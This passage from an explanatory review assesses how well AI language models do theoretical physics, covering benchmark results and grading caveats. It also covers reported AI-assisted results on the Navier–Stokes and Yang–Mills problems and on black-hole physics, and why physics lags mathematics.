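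An agent that remembered the answer to a problem would not be showing that it can reason, but these answers had not been published when the team ran the test. Physicists also rely on methods they have learned, so remembering a method doesn't count against reasoning, and the agents still had to choose a method, adapt it and carry out the calculation. When the agents could search, differences in memory can't explain most of the differences in their scores. All five had access to the same papers, yet they solved between 21 and 49 problems. Gemini and GLM failed the black-string problem even though they had the right paper.

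Most of the problems are variations on published calculations, which the networks may have memorized, so the scores are weak evidence about problems for which no similar calculation has been published.

### Reproducing a result and changing its conditions

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether models can derive known results and whether they can work out what happens when the conditions change. In its 63 Reproduce problems, models must derive a published result without search or code. Many of these problems come from well-known papers that the models have probably seen, including several from the late 1990s that founded a branch of string theory.

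Each of the 43 Discover problems changes something in a published theory, such as a symmetry or a boundary condition. The model must then determine which of the original arguments still hold and derive the consequences of the change. Thirty-seven of the problems use papers from July and August 2026, which were probably too recent to be in the training data.

A model gets credit for a problem only if every part of its answer is right, including the requested derivations and the conditions under which the result holds.

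| Model | Reproduce | Discover without tools | Discover with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65% | 56% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 19% | 40% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49% | 23% | 37% |

Without tools, four of the models scored 9 to 34 percentage points lower on changed conditions (the Discover problems) than on published results (the Reproduce problems). GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, did slightly better on changed conditions, so there is no sign that its success depended on having seen the results before. The two sets are not equally difficult, though, because a typical Discover problem has five parts and a typical Reproduce problem has four. GPT also answered through a chat interface and the other models through a programming interface, which makes comparisons between models less exact.

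The strict marking lowers scores considerably. On Reproduce, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right on average. If its errors were independent, it would get every part of a four-part problem right about 61% of the time. In most of its errors, it left out an argument, for example by stating a result without deriving it. TheoPhysEval, which graded only final answers, would not have penalised these omissions.

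Access to code and papers helped mainly with calculation. Across 209 pairs of answers to the same Discover problems, the number of parts with calculation errors fell from 123 without tools to 67 with them. The number with conceptual errors rose slightly, from 70 to 75. The models also had more room to reason in the runs with tools, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

In a problem about a product of three polynomials, DeepSeek made the conceptual error of inferring that all three must share a root if every two of them do. Suppose the first has the roots 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the second has 1 and 1/4, and the third has 1/2 and 1/4. Every pair shares a root, but no number is a root of all three. Calculating the roots correctly by computer might not have revealed the mistake, because the error was in what DeepSeek inferred from them.

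### Research tests with lower scores

Several other tests of research ability produced much lower scores. *PRL-BENCH* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on theoretical and computational papers published in *Physical Review Letters* since August 2025. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is OpenAI's test of physics, chemistry and biology, with an Olympiad track and a Research track. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduced PhysClosureBench, in which agents receive a research question and have to organise the investigation themselves.

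| Test | Grading | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| PRL-Bench | GPT-5 gives points for final answers and intermediate results | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44 out of 100 |
| FrontierScience, Research track | Points out of 10 for meeting a list of criteria | GPT-5.2, 25% |
| PhysClosureBench | GPT-5.6 Sol judges whether the evidence fully answers the question | Claude Opus 5, 33% of attempts |

The age of the models explains part of the gap. PRL-Bench and FrontierScience date from early 2026, and neither tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

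Grading is another reason to be cautious about PRL-Bench scores. Models could run code but not search the web, and each score is an average over five attempts. A judge model checked the final answer and compared the intermediate results with a prepared list. The tasks leave the method open, but a model that took a different valid route could lose points. The judge was also older than the models it marked, and the reference solutions have had no independent audit like the one that found many errors in physics examinations.

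Still, grading probably doesn't explain all the failures. For most models on PRL-Bench, about half of the errors came from choosing an unsuitable physical model or formula, and only 20% to 30% were mistakes in calculation. But nearly two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were incomplete or unsupported answers, often after it had started the same derivation several times.

FrontierScience is harder than TheoPhysEval partly because OpenAI removed some questions that its own models could already answer, while TheoPhysEval kept such questions. The published part of FrontierScience's Research track has 60 tasks, written by scientists who have or are working towards a doctorate, and only 20 are about physics. GPT-5.2's score of 25% is therefore a poor estimate of its ability in physics alone.

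The same model scored 77% on the Olympiad track. Former olympiad medallists and coaches wrote the track's 100 published questions, which have short answers and specify exactly what to calculate. The PHYRD team's method can also generate practice tasks for training. In one experiment with a 35-billion-parameter model, ordinary supervised training raised the score on the Olympiad questions from 61% to 68%, and further training with the generated tasks raised it to 72%.

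### From an answer to an investigation

PhysClosureBench comes closest to a complete piece of computational research. Its 50 tasks come from published studies, mainly of how matter responds to intense and extremely short laser pulses. Each task specifies the question and the physical setting, and the agent decides what to simulate, which cases to compare and how to check the results. The agent has no network access and between 30 minutes and 12 hours of computing time, depending on the task. Mao and colleagues first reproduced every published result to make sure the tasks were feasible.

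Each attempt received two scores. The first measures how much of the work the agent did correctly, using twenty criteria worth half a point each. The second, from 0 to 4, measures "research closure", meaning how fully the evidence answers the original question. An attempt reaches level 4 only if it establishes the main conclusion, carries out the necessary checks and states where the conclusion applies.

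Seven models made three attempts at each task, for a total of 1,050. Of these attempts, 229 scored at least 8 out of 10 on the criteria, but 83 of those did not reach level 4. In nearly all of the 83, the model set up the problem properly and produced the required data, but in many it did not identify the important features or support an explanation of them.

One task concerns the attoclock, an experiment in which a rotating laser field pulls an electron out of an atom. The angle at which the electron leaves provides information about the timing. The agents had to find out how the atom's remaining charge changes this angle at different laser intensities, and how the answer changes if other electrons screen that charge. Three attempts began with similar calculations:

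- Gemini 3.1 Pro's calculated curves rose, or rose and then fell, but it described them as falling steadily. It reached level 2.
- GPT-5.6 Sol described and explained the curves correctly. Its own calculations also suggested that the simplified model might fail at high intensity, and it did not resolve this problem. It reached level 3.
- Kimi K3 found and corrected an inconsistent sign, explained the curves and justified the limits of its conclusion. It reached level 4.

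Results also varied between attempts. Claude Opus 5 reached level 4 at least once on half of the tasks, but in all three attempts on only 18%. If every task had the same 33% chance of success, it would have succeeded three times in a row on fewer than 4% of tasks. It could therefore reach level 4 reliably on some tasks, but only by luck or not at all on others.

The exact percentages may be inaccurate. GPT-5.6 Sol marked all the attempts, including its own. Physicists who reviewed 200 of the individual judgements agreed with 82% of them, but with only 76% of those that affected the closure level.

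Even so, older models don't fully explain the gap between PhysClosureBench and TheoPhysEval, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was tested on both. With search, it solved 27 of TheoPhysEval's 50 unpublished problems (54%), but it reached level 4 in only 10.7% of its attempts on PhysClosureBench. The tests cover different subjects and also require different work. In TheoPhysEval, a physicist has already decided what to calculate, and a correct number earns full credit. An agent that calculated the attoclock curves correctly could have passed such a question even if it had then misread them as Gemini did.

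## Use in physics research

Physicists usually choose the question themselves, give an AI agent some of the steps rather than the whole investigation, and check its results. How much credit the model deserves therefore depends on who posed the question, who did each step and how the answer was checked.

### Calculations that physicists hand over

Physicists use language models most often for long calculations. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports that Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist of quantum gravity, uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. The particle physicist Sarah Demers of Yale told Quanta Magazine (2026) that the newest language models are "massively speeding up calculations" in theoretical physics.

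In October 2026 the Turkish physicist Emre Onur Kahya wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original took him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. The Chinese essayist 任平生 (2026) adds in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* that Claude found errors in the thesis, none of which changed its conclusion. Kahya had already chosen the question and could compare the result with his own. The thesis, or papers based on it, may also have been in the training data, so the case is better evidence that Claude can do such calculations quickly than that it can do original research.

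Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin contributed one of the faulty solutions that TheoPhysEval corrected. He now gives GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers to check every day. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans. That alone proves little, because, as 任平生 notes, a model asked to look for mistakes will always find something to criticise. The corrections to TheoPhysEval are stronger evidence, since the physicists who made the errors confirmed the corrections.

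Some uses go beyond checking and repeating old work. Chandra and colleagues distinguish between experts who use agents in their research and agents that solve a well-defined problem by themselves. Their examples of the first kind include a 2026 proof by the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi about jamming, which happens when grains are packed so tightly that they lock together. Near that point, many quantities follow power laws, and the proof establishes an identity between the exponents. The problem was a decade old, according to the headline of Dumé (2026), *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*.

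Their example of the second is a calculation by Claude in quantum field theory that the physicist and science writer Matthew von Hippel described in September 2026. Physicists calculate how particles scatter as a series,

$$A=A_0+gA_1+g^2A_2+\dots$$

where $g$ measures the strength of the force. Each further term adds a loop to the diagrams that represent it, and the work grows very quickly with the number of loops. Claude worked at nine loops. The rules for such a calculation are fixed and an answer exists, so it resembles the problems in TheoPhysEval, only longer.

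Ansari and colleagues cite other cases, including one described by Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who supervised Claude as if it were a graduate student. They say models derived these new results with expert guidance or outside verification.

This activity has increased the number of papers. 任平生 reports that the preprint server arXiv received about 30% more papers in theoretical high-energy physics from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Annual growth had never exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years. Many of the new papers are roughly written, and nobody has time to read them all, so the increase does not measure progress.

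Testimony from physicists like Karch and Maldacena is good evidence that the models are useful, because they can judge a calculation and have no need to keep using a tool that doesn't help them. But their testimony can't show how often the models succeed, since interviewees remember striking successes better than abandoned attempts, and physicists who tried the models and gave up are less likely to appear in an article about AI. Some interviewees also have ties to the companies. OpenAI gives Karch an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free.

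### A singularity in the equations of fluid flow

The best-documented case is on the border between physics and mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that cannot be compressed:

$$\frac{\partial\mathbf u}{\partial t}+(\mathbf u\cdot\nabla)\mathbf u=-\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p+\nu\nabla^2\mathbf u+\mathbf f,\qquad\nabla\cdot\mathbf u=0$$

Here $\mathbf u$ is the velocity at each point, $\rho$ the density, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $\mathbf f$ any outside force per unit of mass. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it per unit of mass.

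Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blow-up. This might happen because of the term in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change. A much simpler equation, $dv/dt=v^2$, shows how. A speed that starts at 1 follows $v=1/(1-t)$, so it reaches 10 at $t=0.9$, 100 at $t=0.99$, and infinity at $t=1$. Viscosity works against this by smoothing out differences in speed, but nobody knew whether it would always prevent a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for the answer.

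In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that a singularity can form in a fluid described by the Navier–Stokes equations. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches into a thin thread and keeps speeding up. The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. If such a region halved in length, width and height while the fluid in it doubled in speed, its volume would fall to an eighth and the square of the speed would quadruple, so its kinetic energy would halve.

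The Clay Institute's official formulation has four versions. Two ask for a proof that the motion always stays smooth, and two ask for a counterexample. The model proved both counterexample versions, which allow an outside force. Whether the same fluid could blow up without an outside force is a separate question.

People made most of the strategic decisions. On September 1, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems, OpenAI's staff set the model to work on all the open ones. They gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents and added some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours by proving that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up without any outside force. The staff then chose Navier–Stokes as the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium Problems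 and gave them the Euler proof. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used OpenAI's Codex to collect the best ideas and pass them on.

The agents had a proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the successful group, and the Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

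The main idea also had human origins. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had built singularities out of an infinite series of layers, each a smooth solution of the equations. Their difficulty was that the forces on the layers, though smooth one by one, could add up to a force that was not. The sum

$$\sin(4x)/2+\sin(16x)/4+\sin(64x)/8+\dots$$

has the same problem. Each term is half as high as the one before but twice as steep, so the total height stays finite while the slopes grow without limit. The step that remained was to find layers whose combined force is smooth.

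Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's team relied heavily on this work, as did Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who announced AI-assisted results on related problems 12 hours earlier. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from his and Alpöge's work with its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before it was released, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was thrilled by the solution and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

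The proof is a major result about the equations but has no immediate practical consequences. The equations treat a fluid as infinitely divisible, whereas water consists of molecules. Water also stops behaving like an incompressible fluid as its speed approaches the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 metres per second, which is far below the infinite speed of the singularity. An experiment could not produce the singularity and is not needed to check the proof.

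### Does Yang–Mills theory exist?

In late October OpenAI announced a result on another Millennium Problem, this one about a theory that physicists use every day. In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. In one common notation, the strength of its field is

$$F_{\mu\nu}=\partial_\mu A_\nu-\partial_\nu A_\mu+g\,(A_\mu A_\nu-A_\nu A_\mu)$$

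where the subscripts label directions in space and time. In electromagnetism each $A$ is an ordinary number, and since $2\times3=3\times2$, the last term vanishes. In the theory of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, each $A$ is a matrix. The product of two matrices can depend on their order, so the last term survives, and the field acts on itself.

Taken literally, the quantum version of the theory gives infinite answers. Physicists have reliable ways around this, such as replacing space and time with a grid of points and repeating the calculation with finer and finer grids. Proving that the theory exists roughly means proving that such a procedure leads to a definite theory that satisfies a list of axioms. The Millennium Problem also requires a proof of the mass gap, meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI's result concerned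 only existence. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that the company also announced proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong force, and for a theory that extends the Standard Model of particle physics to very small scales.

The company did not publish the proof at first. It sent the material to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory, and Gross formed a committee of five theorists to examine it. The written version ran to 1,147 pages, and mathematicians pressed the committee to release it (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). On November 10 the committee released the Lean version, which had passed a machine check. According to 任平生, the committee members said they had used AI to digest the code and did not fully understand the proof.

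People still had to check whether the theorem proved was the one announced, which Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe as the hard question in the committee's later report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem can be too weak in this way if it establishes only that some theory obeys the usual axioms, because a field whose particles never affect one another also obeys them. Such a theorem would be true but of no interest. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

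Douglas and colleagues also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it built on. On November 25 they released the rest of OpenAI's material, including the parts that go beyond pure Yang–Mills theory, and marked it as unassessed.

The dispute is now mostly about how important the result is. 任平生 reports that critics say the official problem description explicitly excludes this weaker kind of existence proof, so OpenAI exaggerated when it presented the result as half of a Millennium Problem. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on von Hippel's blog 4 gravitons, calls existence "just the first step" of the prize problem. Most physicists had not considered it urgent, since their approximations and simulations were well tested. Von Hippel thinks a rigorous definition could help in some controversial corner case where only a proof would convince sceptics.

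Physicists reacted more calmly than mathematicians did. They had trusted the theory for decades because accelerator experiments agree with it, and an existence proof changes none of its predictions. But the proof settles a question that few people knew enough mathematics and physics to attempt. The model contributed a lot to the proof, but the question, the axioms and much of the approach already existed.

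### Two problems about black holes

Both problems that Claude Fable 5.2 solved in November came from theoretical physicists. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) describes them as part of the search for a quantum theory of gravity.

The first goes back to 1983, when Stephen Hawking and Don Page studied black holes in anti-de Sitter space, a theoretical universe that acts like a closed box. Hot gas cannot escape from it, so gas and black holes can compete. At a given temperature $T$, the winner is whichever has the lower free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. For a black hole of radius $r$ in a box-like universe of size $L$, in suitable units,

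$$T=\frac{1+3r^2/L^2}{4\pi r},\qquad F=\frac r4\left(1-\frac{r^2}{L^2}\right)$$

The gas has a free energy of almost zero, and the state with the lower free energy is favored. A black hole's free energy is positive if its radius $r$ is smaller than $L$ and negative if it is larger, so the black hole becomes favored at $r=L$, where the temperature is $1/(\pi L)$. At that temperature, a universe full of gas suddenly turns into one with a black hole already as large as $L$, much as water boils.

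Theorists can translate such a universe into a quantum theory without gravity that lives on its boundary. There it was unclear whether the change is also abrupt or happens gradually. Textbook models of phase transitions show how the answer can depend on a single number. Let $x$ measure how far a system has moved into its new phase, and let its free energy be

$$F(x)=ax^2+bx^4+x^6$$

where $a$ falls as the temperature rises. The system settles at the lowest point of this curve. If $b=2$, that point stays at $x=0$ until $a$ reaches zero and then moves away gradually. If $b=-2$, then at $a=1$ the formula becomes $x^2(1-x^2)^2$, which is zero at both $x=0$ and $x=1$. As soon as $a$ drops below 1, the system jumps from one to the other.

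In 2003, physicists listed the calculations needed to answer the black-hole question, but these were so laborious that nobody finished them. 任平生 reports that several copies of Claude worked as a group, did each step independently and compared their results. They found that the change is abrupt. Copies of one model may make the same mistake, so a calculation by another team would be valuable.

The second problem is set in a simplified universe with only two dimensions of space. Physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity there either, but they can rule out self-contradictory theories, and this limits how heavy the lightest black hole can be. Using a method from mathematicians' work on packing spheres in many dimensions, Claude found the exact limit and produced a proof, confirmed by Lean, that nobody can lower it further.

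Anthropic acknowledges that neither universe is ours. But physicists had asked both questions to understand gravity, and both had been open for years. The hard part of the first was carrying out a calculation that people had already laid out. For the second, the model also had to bring in an idea from another field, which is closer to what physicists mean by insight.

### A theory of gravity without a referee

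In a November 25 paper, a Stanford theorist who also works for OpenAI presented a quantum theory of gravity and a calculation of the entropy of black holes. No program can decide whether these results are right. In the acknowledgements, the physicist credits GPT-6 Astra with help on several calculations and proofs over some months, which used about 400 million tokens. OpenAI's leaders shared the paper, and it spread widely.

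Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls the author a serious physicist but says the paper "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. Part of the objection concerns the whole approach, known as canonical quantisation. It starts from a classical theory and replaces quantities such as position $x$ and momentum $p$ with quantum operators, whose order matters. Classically, $x^2p^2$ is one expression. Its quantum counterparts include

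$$xp^2x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12\left(x^2p^2+p^2x^2\right)$$

which differ by $\hbar^2$, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. The classical theory does not determine which to use, so the same starting point can lead to different quantum theories. Nor does the approach guarantee that the result behaves like general relativity when quantum effects are small.

任平生 reports that other physicists went through the paper step by step and found that it postponed or assumed the hardest parts, such as a physically reasonable quantum state and a proof that the theory has the symmetries of general relativity. This kind of criticism takes experts days or weeks and seldom ends in a verdict that everyone accepts. A language model can help write such a paper much faster than experts can assess it.

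### Attempts that fell short

Published successes are a selected sample of attempts. In September, OpenAI began work on all six Millennium Problems then open and solved one. Its staff soon moved agents away from the other five, so one in six isn't a fair success rate. Reports of failure are therefore especially useful, and two of them concern physics directly.

Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of a kind that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. The team mentions this attempt only briefly, so it is hard to tell how difficult the problems were or how long the agents worked on them. Nothing published since contradicts the result, but agents can solve some open problems in theoretical physics. Claude solved two in November.

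In October, Chandra and colleagues wrote that autonomous agents had not achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They knew about the Navier–Stokes proof but counted it as mathematics. The later Yang–Mills proof and black-hole results count as notable breakthroughs if it is enough to settle a question that theorists had left open for decades. But no agent has yet led work that produced a new law or a confirmed prediction about nature, and in December 任平生 still found no major physical discovery led by AI.

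### Why physics has moved more slowly than mathematics

One explanation is that testing theories against nature is slow and expensive. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," Suvrat Raju, who helped to lead TheoPhysEval, told Kagan-Kans. Beyond such calculations, theorists often cannot tell whether an answer is right. To observe the quantum effects of gravity directly, they would need a particle collider with about $10^{15}$ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which has a radius of about 4.3 kilometres. With today's magnets, the radius would have to grow in proportion to the energy, to $4.3\times10^{15}$ kilometres, or about 450 light years. An agent might produce dozens of consistent theories of quantum gravity, and physicists would have no way to choose between them.

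This explains the situation in quantum gravity better than in the rest of physics. For the cuprate superconductors, physicists need a new experiment less than they need a theory that is simple enough to calculate with and accounts for all the existing measurements.

Another explanation is that agents choose problems poorly, as Chandra and colleagues noticed. Physicists share a rough sense of which questions are interesting, though they are far from a consensus. They acquire this sense partly by doing calculations. The TheoPhysEval team now advises against assigning beginners calculations like those in its test just to get the answer, because an agent can supply it.

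Agents are also poor at changing direction, according to the same team. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is still interesting. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes fits this observation. The agents found the proofs, but people included the easier Euler problem, saw what its solution made possible and redirected the work. However, this was one project, and the staff may have stepped in before the agents had a chance to change direction themselves.

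The amount spent on a problem probably matters too. Running GPT-6 Astra on a typical TheoPhysEval problem cost only a few dollars, while the Navier–Stokes project cost several million. If companies spent that much on a well-posed open problem in a field like the theory of superconductors, AI in physics might lag less behind AI in mathematics. One physicist, whose estimate 任平生 repeats, puts the lag at six to twelve months.

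Physicists disagree about how long these obstacles will last. Oppenheim, who firmly rejected the November paper, still thinks it is probably "only a matter of time" before AI makes real progress on quantum gravity. Others expect models to take most of the creative steps in theoretical physics by the summer of 2027. Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who works on black holes, points out that no Lean certificate can establish that a theory of quantum gravity is the right one. Most of Harlow's effort goes into working out what to do, and perhaps 95% of the work is finished by the time there is something to calculate. A model that did every calculation instantly would speed up that kind of research by only about 5%, but it would make research five times as fast for a physicist who spends 80% of the time calculating.
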